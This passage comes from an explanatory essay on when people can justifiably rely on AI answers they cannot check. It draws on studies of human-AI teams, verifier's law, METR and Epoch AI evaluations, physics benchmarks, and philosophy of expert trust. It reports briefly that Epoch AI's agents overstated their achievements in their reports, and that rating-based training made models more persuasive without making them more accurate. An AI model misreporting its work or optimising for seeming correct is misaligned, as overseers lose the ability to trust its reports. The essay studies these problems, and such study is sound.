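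On the 280 sentences where the system's confidence was 62% or lower, people were more accurate than the system (71.3% compared with 60.5%). Using people's verdicts for those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, or to 91.3% when people were shown the evidence the system had found. People had to check only 15% of the sentences, though the 50 runs added to the computing bill. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

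When people also saw the system's verdict, reasoning and confidence, they relied on it too much. As they gained practice, even the evidence stopped helping, and some of the other forms of assistance made them less accurate.

Shi and colleagues found a similar problem when they gave people a model's three best answers, each with a short reason. On questions the model got wrong, people with this help were right 20.6% of the time, compared with 36.7% for people without it. People with help did better on questions the model got right, so overall accuracy hardly changed. An employer who looked only at overall accuracy wouldn't notice that people were correcting fewer of the model's mistakes. The study wasn't designed to isolate the cause, so the help may not explain the whole drop. Still, the results fit Fok and Weld's theory, since a list of answers with reasons gives people much less that they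 can check than a quotation does.

Combining people's and models' separate verdicts doesn't always help much. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a gain of only 0.4 percentage points over AI alone. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, and it is hard to tell in advance which ones those are.

Models tend to make the same errors, which limits how much a second model can help. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between two models' errors, compared with 0.41 between people's errors and a model's. Adding more models won't help if they all miss the same kind of error, as they did with some of Litvak's deletions.

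### Papers and proofs that are easier to check

Ma proposed in May 2026 that authors publish a "blueprint" with each paper so that readers don't have to reconstruct its argument themselves. A blueprint is a diagram with a box for each claim, assumption and piece of evidence, and arrows showing which ones support which. A reader could check one claim by following its arrows, without reading the rest of the paper. If a blueprint takes the author ten hours to make and saves each careful reader half an hour, it saves time overall only if more than 20 careful readers check the paper.

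The design also deals with claims that support a conclusion only in combination. Ma's example is the argument that science's old filters have weakened, which needs three premises: plausible papers used to be hard to write, they no longer are, and checking hasn't become easier to the same degree. The blueprint joins all three in a "synthesis" box, where a reader can examine the step from premises to conclusion.

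An author can still hide a weak step in the prose inside a blueprint's box. Software can flag an unsupported claim or a suspicious synthesis box, but a person has to judge whether the reasoning holds. A model can also generate a plausible blueprint as easily as a plausible paper. Ma acknowledges these problems and the risk that journals will demand more from authors without saving reviewers much time. Nobody has fully tested whether blueprints reduce the work of checking. Ma suggests comparing how many errors reviewers find with and without them.

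Ma took the idea from leanblueprint, a tool that mathematicians use to divide a long proof into small statements. Many people, including non-experts, can work on different statements at once because Lean checks each proof. Scientific claims have no such automatic check, so a blueprint can make them easier to inspect but can't certify them.

Where a formal proof is possible, it can save a lot of reading. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, points out that Fermat's Last Theorem has a short statement and a proof hundreds of pages long. If the proof is written in Lean, which checks it automatically, a person can skip reading it. Companies use the same method for software. Amazon Web Services, for example, uses Lean to verify Cedar, a language for writing access rules. But a person or a model has to write the formal proof, and somebody still has to check that the formal statement matches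 what was intended.

Miranda also believes that mathematics could in principle express most of what people care about, even love. But a formal proof that a merger will raise profits would need assumptions about customers and competitors. Lean could check only whether the conclusion follows from those assumptions, and somebody would still have to find out whether they are true.

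## What can justify relying on a claim that nobody can afford to check?

Suppose a model has answered 1,000 questions for a company's managers. Their staff checked 900 of the answers and found that 98% were right. Nobody could check the other 100, which were about matters like whether to merge with a rival. The usual argument for trusting those 100 is that the model was right on nearly all the answers people checked, so it is probably right on the rest.

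If the staff had picked the 900 answers at random, the argument would be sound, and they could expect about two errors in the other 100. But they skipped those 100 because they were hard to check, and whatever makes an answer hard to check may also make it hard to get right. The staff would have seen the same results from the 900 even if only 60 of the other 100 were right. The argument therefore needs a second premise, that the unchecked claims resemble the checked ones in whatever affects the model's accuracy.

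That premise can fail even when the two groups look alike. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals, according to *AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. That helps identify sepsis patients in old records, but a warning has little value once a doctor has started treatment.

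### Franklin and Collins on calibration

Scientists face the same problem when they measure something for the first time. Allan Franklin, a physicist turned historian and philosopher of science, argues that they can calibrate an instrument by testing it on samples they already understand. For example, hydrogen gives off light at well-known wavelengths. If a new spectrometer measures those wavelengths correctly, a physicist has good reason to believe its reading for an unknown gas.

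The sociologist Harry Collins objected in *Changing Order* (1985) that calibration assumes the new signal is like the old one. His main case was Joseph Weber, who announced in 1969 that large aluminium bars had detected gravitational waves. Other physicists built similar detectors and found nothing. To compare the detectors, they gave the bars small electrical pulses of known energy, and Weber's critics picked these up much better than Weber did. But Weber could reply that real gravitational waves might have a different shape, which his way of processing the data would detect better. Nobody had ever seen a real one, so the pulses couldn't establish whose detector was better at finding them.

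Franklin answered that physicists hadn't relied on the pulses alone. Some critics had also processed their data using Weber's method and still found nothing. Weber had made a programming error and had reported matching signals from two detectors whose clocks were more than four hours apart.

Collins is right that known samples can't show that the unknown one resembles them, but as Franklin points out, other evidence can. For a spectrometer, that evidence includes the theory of light, which explains why the same glass bends light from an unknown gas the same way it bends light from hydrogen. No comparably strong theory explains when a language model that is good at contract law will also be good at choosing mergers, so people have to test for it.

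Most existing tests can't show how reliable AI is on claims that are too expensive to check. *Into the Unknown* (2026) points out that benchmarks for research agents grade each submission against an "anchor", such as a published result, which exists because a person has already done the work. These benchmarks therefore include only problems that people could solve.

A better test would be to fully check a few claims from the unchecked group. Often "nobody can afford to check" means only that nobody can afford to check everything. But a few checks don't prove much. If ten out of ten claims are right, the error rate could still be as high as 26%. In Lijo's example, it took 352 audits without an error to justify not checking. Long tasks also make every test expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* considers having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks.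 That would take at least 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the cost of writing the tasks.

### Verifier's law

Wei's "verifier's law" is a reason to expect models to do better on claims that people can check. Under this law, tasks that are easier to check are easier for AI to learn, and Wei predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify.

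The reasoning depends on reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. A model attempts a task many times, a checker scores each attempt, and the training adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Wei lists five properties that help:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at once.
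4. The score closely follows the real quality of the solution.
5. The score can rank solutions, not just pass or fail them.

Writing a program that has good tests meets at least the first four conditions. A computer that takes a minute to test each attempt can score 10,080 attempts in a week. Designing a new diet fails the second condition badly, because a five-year trial scores only one diet.

Wei expects a "jagged edge", with AI much smarter at verifiable tasks. If so, a track record on checkable tasks covers the tasks where training worked best, and it overstates how reliable the model is on other tasks.

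When developers can't check answers automatically, they often train models on people's ratings, which can reflect only how good an answer seems. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that such training could make a model's answers more convincing but no more accurate, so people approved more of the wrong ones. An answer that nobody can check may therefore come from a model whose training did more to make it persuasive than accurate.

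Wei's evidence for the law is weaker than the word "law" suggests. Wei observes that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far, but also notes that a hard-to-verify benchmark would struggle to become popular. Most of the benchmarks AI solved would therefore be easy to verify even if AI did equally well on tasks that are hard to verify. The law also covers only how easily a model learns a task by training on that task, not how much training on mathematics and code improves a model at other things.

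### Do models do worse where checking is hard?

In November 2026 METR tested models on tasks with checkable answers and on tasks that are hard to score. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measures a task's length by how long it takes skilled people, and reports the length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length was doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks, and had reached up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. Models were also improving on the tasks that are hard to score.

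AI models were still weak at some tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents whole research projects. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 to spend on the model. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper. The agents did nearly all the engineering by themselves, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing faults on rented computers, but the reviewers gave their papers 2 and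 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents began with ideas much like the original authors', then abandoned the best ones after small tests on poor data. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents mostly added caveats and carried on. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures.

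Two projects are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. But anonymous conference review, the usual alternative, is inconsistent. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments at the NeurIPS conference in which two committees judged the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

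The AI reviewers never approved a draft in the agents' rounds of self-review, and they raised many of the same objections as the human experts. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. Models may already be better at judging research than at doing it, which would help people check AI output, but the researchers would have needed some good papers to test this.

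*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), which Epoch AI published in October, describes a test that asked agents to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that the models hadn't seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing. The task has a clear score, because anyone can measure how much a training method improves a model. But each measurement takes expensive computing, which makes the task slow to learn from by Wei's standards. The agents' reports also overstated what they had achieved. A manager who read only the report would have thought too highly of the work, even though a measurement could have corrected that impression.

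Agents also fail at some tasks where checking is easy. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a study of agents inside the company. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). Computers can test code, so many of those failures must have a cause other than the difficulty of checking.

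High test scores may also be weak evidence that a model can do ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. The evidence for a gap is fairly good, but there is less evidence that it is growing. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, and cautions that progress on harder-to-verify tasks may not have sped up as much. But METR found improvement on hard-to-score tasks too, and without a common scale it is difficult to tell whether performance is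 improving faster on those or on verifiable tasks.

Kapoor and colleagues support their view with the study by Kirgis and colleagues, which all three of them helped to write, so the two papers shouldn't count as independent opinions. That study also measured open-ended research at only one point in time. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay about the study, its authors acknowledge that they are known for a particular position on self-improving AI, which could influence their research. They recruited collaborators who disagreed with them and published the agents' logs where they could.

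### Evidence that accuracy carries over

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on the other side. It collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in different areas of theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and the ability to run code, got 49 of the 50 final answers right at an average cost of less than $3.

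The researchers first thought Astra had made several more mistakes. When they went back to the experts who had supplied those problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. The experts corrected their solutions, and Astra's answers turned out to be right.

These results justify some reliance on unchecked claims. If a physicist asks the same agent for a new calculation of this kind and doesn't have a day to check it, the answer is probably right. The agent failed once in 50 calculations, so its true error rate could still be as high as about 9%. The rate could also be higher than the test result if Astra and an expert ever made the same mistake, because the researchers would have marked that answer correct.

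The results don't justify much reliance on a model's opinion of which physics problems are worth solving, because every problem in the test had a definite answer that was easy to verify and hard to guess. Chandra and colleagues write that, in their experience, agents concentrate on details a physicist might find dull when asked for new problems, and are poor at switching to an easier but equally interesting problem when stuck. The researchers haven't measured this, and they note that others' experiences may differ.

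Models' results vary even on physics problems with reference answers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PHYRD*, tested five models on deriving published results and on working out what follows when the theoretical assumptions change. Scores ranged from 49% to 68% on the published results and, without access to tools, from 19% to 74% on the changed assumptions. A user therefore can't assume that two models with similar records on familiar work will do equally well on unfamiliar work.

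A track record can also make a model look worse than it is. The experts' errors in TheoPhysEval would have lowered Astra's score by several points if nobody had looked into them. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) also reports that experts found broken evaluations when they regraded leading physics benchmarks.

Peter Hase and colleagues reported in 2024 that models trained on easy questions often did about as well on hard questions as models trained on the hard ones. This is useful because developers may have reliable answers only to the easy questions. But the researchers needed answers to the hard questions to measure the effect, so somebody could check those too.

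Accuracy therefore carries over to new problems of a similar kind, and sometimes to harder ones. The evidence that it does so is much weaker for tasks where people disagree about what counts as a good answer. A track record in physics calculations is a good reason to trust another physics calculation, a weaker reason to trust a physics research plan, and hardly any reason to trust advice about a merger.

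### Hardwig on depending on experts

People have always relied on claims they can't check, mostly by trusting other people. In "Epistemic Dependence" (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that such trust is often rational. His example was a physics paper with 99 authors. The experiment took more work than one person could do in a lifetime, and no single author understood every part of it. If people could know only what they had the evidence for themselves, none of the 99 would know the experiment's result. Hardwig concluded that someone can have good reason to believe a claim without having the evidence for it, if they have good reason to think someone else has it.

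Readers can rely on some of what a model writes because someone else has the evidence. If a model correctly reports the result of a drug trial, the researchers who ran the trial have the evidence, and the reader depends on the model only to pass on the result. But if a model writes that a merger will succeed, perhaps no one has the evidence. When a model made up three different birthdays for Kalai, only Kalai had evidence of the date, and the model wasn't passing on that evidence.

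Hardwig added in a 1991 paper that trusting experts means trusting their character as well as their skill. An expert has to be honest, competent and careful, and know where their expertise ends. People can ask equivalent questions about a model's behaviour, whether or not it has a character. The answers so far are mixed. Kirgis and colleagues read their agents' logs and found no significant sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results. The agents had dropped attractive claims when the data didn't support them. Epoch AI's agents overstated their results in a broadly similar task. Honest reporting on one project is another track record, and it may not carry over to the next.

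### Goldman's five sources of evidence

In 2001, the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson can choose between two experts who disagree. Goldman listed five sources of evidence:

1. The arguments each expert gives, including their replies to the other
2. Whether other experts agree
3. What people who assess experts think of them, including qualifications
4. The experts' interests and biases
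5. Their track records

A layperson often can't follow the arguments in an expert debate, but Goldman thought they could still learn something from how the debate goes. If one expert answers every objection promptly and the other keeps avoiding them, the first probably knows more. This is weak evidence even with people, since some are better debaters. It is weaker still with language models, which can produce quick and fluent replies on either side of a question.

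Goldman warned that agreement among experts is evidence only to the extent that they think independently. If a guru has a thousand followers who believe whatever the guru believes, their agreement adds nothing. Asking one model the same question ten times is close to polling those followers. Asking models from different companies is better, but the models Shi and colleagues tested tended to make the same errors.

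Qualifications work for people partly because human abilities tend to go together. Someone who passes a medical exam can usually also take a patient's history, notice that the patient is frightened and read a badly written note. The exam doesn't test all of this, but examiners know from long experience what kind of person passes. A model can pass the same exam with a very different mix of strengths, so the exam is a worse guide to the abilities it doesn't test. For example, the models with the best scores on Epoch AI's index still weren't good enough for the office work in Hong's test.

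Interests and biases are in one respect easier to investigate in a model than in a human consultant. A user can ask a model for the same advice in separate conversations and compare the answers, as with the shop in Leeds, while most consultants would remember the first meeting. But the manager can't see every influence on the model's advice, including the developer's commercial interests.

Track records are the source of justification where models do best. Goldman noted that a layperson can sometimes check an expert's claims when the time comes, such as whether a predicted eclipse happens, without understanding how the expert arrived at them. A model can answer thousands of checkable questions in a day, and because every copy of it is the same, a test of one copy applies to all of them. A surgeon builds a record more slowly, and that record isn't evidence about other surgeons. But a surgeon's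 record stays relevant for longer, because developers release new versions of models every few months. Any track record also supports only claims similar to the ones checked. Correct eclipse predictions support an astronomer's other predictions about the sky, but not the astronomer's views on unrelated subjects.

### Credence goods

Economists study a similar problem in markets. In 1973, Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term "credence goods" for things whose quality buyers can't judge even after using them. If a mechanic replaces a car's gearbox and the car then runs well, the owner still doesn't know whether a new seal costing a fiftieth as much would have fixed it. Similarly, when a company follows strategic advice and does well, its managers often can't tell whether they needed the advice.

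When buyers can't tell how much they need, sellers can profit from selling them too much. In one field experiment in Switzerland, a test patient who needed no treatment visited 180 dentists, and 28% of them recommended treatment. Repeat business doesn't solve this problem as it does for restaurants, because patients won't leave a dentist for overtreating them if they never find out.

The incentives of the person making a claim can help justify relying on it without checking. A doctor who earns nothing from selling drugs has less reason to prescribe too many. A second mechanic who won't get the repair job has no reason to exaggerate the fault. A seller who has to pay when the repair doesn't work has a reason not to do too little. In 2011, Uwe Dulleck, Rudolf Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter published a laboratory experiment in which 936 people played buyers and sellers. Making sellers liable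 for inadequate treatment made the market work much better. Letting buyers see which treatment they had received or letting sellers build a reputation helped only a little.

Some of this carries over to AI. A company can ask one developer's model for a recommendation and a competing developer's model to criticise it, or avoid taking advice on software purchases from a model whose developer sells the software. Liability is the most promising remedy in the experiment, but it can apply only to the people and firms behind a model, since a model has no money to lose. Somebody also has to establish that the advice was bad. A court can do that when a bridge falls down, but it would be much harder with a merger that did less well than another might have, so liability is weakest for the claims that are hardest to check.

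### Using a claim without believing it

These grounds will often give a claim only partial support. A person can still use the claim without deciding whether to believe it. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen distinguished belief, which is a tendency to feel that something is true, from acceptance, which is a policy of treating it as true for some purpose. A lawyer can accept that a client is innocent when preparing the defence and privately doubt it.

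A claim needs the least justification when it is used as a hypothesis. Suppose a model suggests that a patient with unexplained tiredness has a rare disease, and that such suggestions are right only one time in 20. A doctor would be foolish to start treatment on that basis. But if a simple blood test can rule the disease out, the suggestion is worth having, because 20 tests would find, on average, one patient whom the doctor might have missed. The model's reliability matters less here because the doctor can test the suggestion instead of trusting it.

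Other claims can't be tested first, and someone has to decide whether to act on them. Whether a check is worthwhile then depends on the decision as much as on the model.

### How much is a check worth?

Suppose a model recommends opening a shop in Leeds, and the managers think the shop has a 70% chance of success. If it succeeds the company gains £300,000, and if it fails the company loses £200,000. The expected gain from opening is:

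0.7 × £300,000 − 0.3 × £200,000 = £150,000

A perfect check would save the company £200,000 in the 30% of cases where the shop would fail, so it would be worth £60,000, the most any check could be worth.

The company can't buy a perfect check, but it could run a market stall in Leeds for three months at a cost of £25,000. Suppose that if the shop would succeed, the stall has a 90% chance of doing well, and that if the shop would fail, the stall has a 20% chance. If the company opens the shop only when the stall does well, the expected gain before paying for the stall is:

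0.7 × 0.9 × £300,000 − 0.3 × 0.2 × £200,000 = £177,000

This is £27,000 more than opening without the stall, so the stall is only just worth its cost. The table shows what the stall would be worth if the managers had started with a different estimate.

| Chance that the shop would succeed | Expected gain without the stall | Expected gain with the stall, before its cost | Value of the stall |
|---|---|---|---|
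| 10% | £0 (don't open) | £0 | £0 |
| 30% | £0 (don't open) | £53,000 | £53,000 |
| 40% | £0 (either choice) | £84,000 | £84,000 |
| 70% | £150,000 (open) | £177,000 | £27,000 |
| 90% | £250,000 (open) | £250,000 | £0 |

The stall is equally informative in every row, but it is worth nothing in the first and last because no result would change the decision. The managers should open the shop if its chance of success is above 40%. If they initially put that chance at 90% and the stall does badly, it falls to 53%, so they should still open the shop. If they initially put it at 10% and the stall does well, it rises to 33%, so they should still stay out.

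The managers' 70% is partly a guess about how far to trust the model, and they may not be able to work out the right figure from its track record. But they don't need an exact figure, because the stall is worth more than the £25,000 it costs if the chance of success is anywhere between about 21% and 71%. Someone who can't say how reliable a model is on a question like this can often still judge whether the chance falls in a range that wide. Near either end of the range, the stall is worth about what it costs, so it hardly matters which way the managers decide.

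A plan that is easier to reverse may be better than either. Suppose the landlord offers a lease that the company can end after a year. The higher rent reduces the gain from a successful shop to £280,000, but leaving early limits the loss from a failed one to £60,000. With a 70% chance of success, the expected gain is £178,000, compared with £150,000 for the ordinary lease and £152,000 for the stall after subtracting its cost. The flexible lease has a higher expected gain than the ordinary lease unless the chance of success is above 87.5%. It also makes the model's advice less important, because the shop is worth opening if its chance of success is above about 18%, instead of 40%.

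Companies can't cheaply undo a merger after a year's trial, but they can divide some large decisions into steps, for example by selling one product together before combining the two firms. When a decision can't be divided, managers have no cheap way to limit the loss from a wrong answer, so they should want a higher chance of success before they act on the model's advice.
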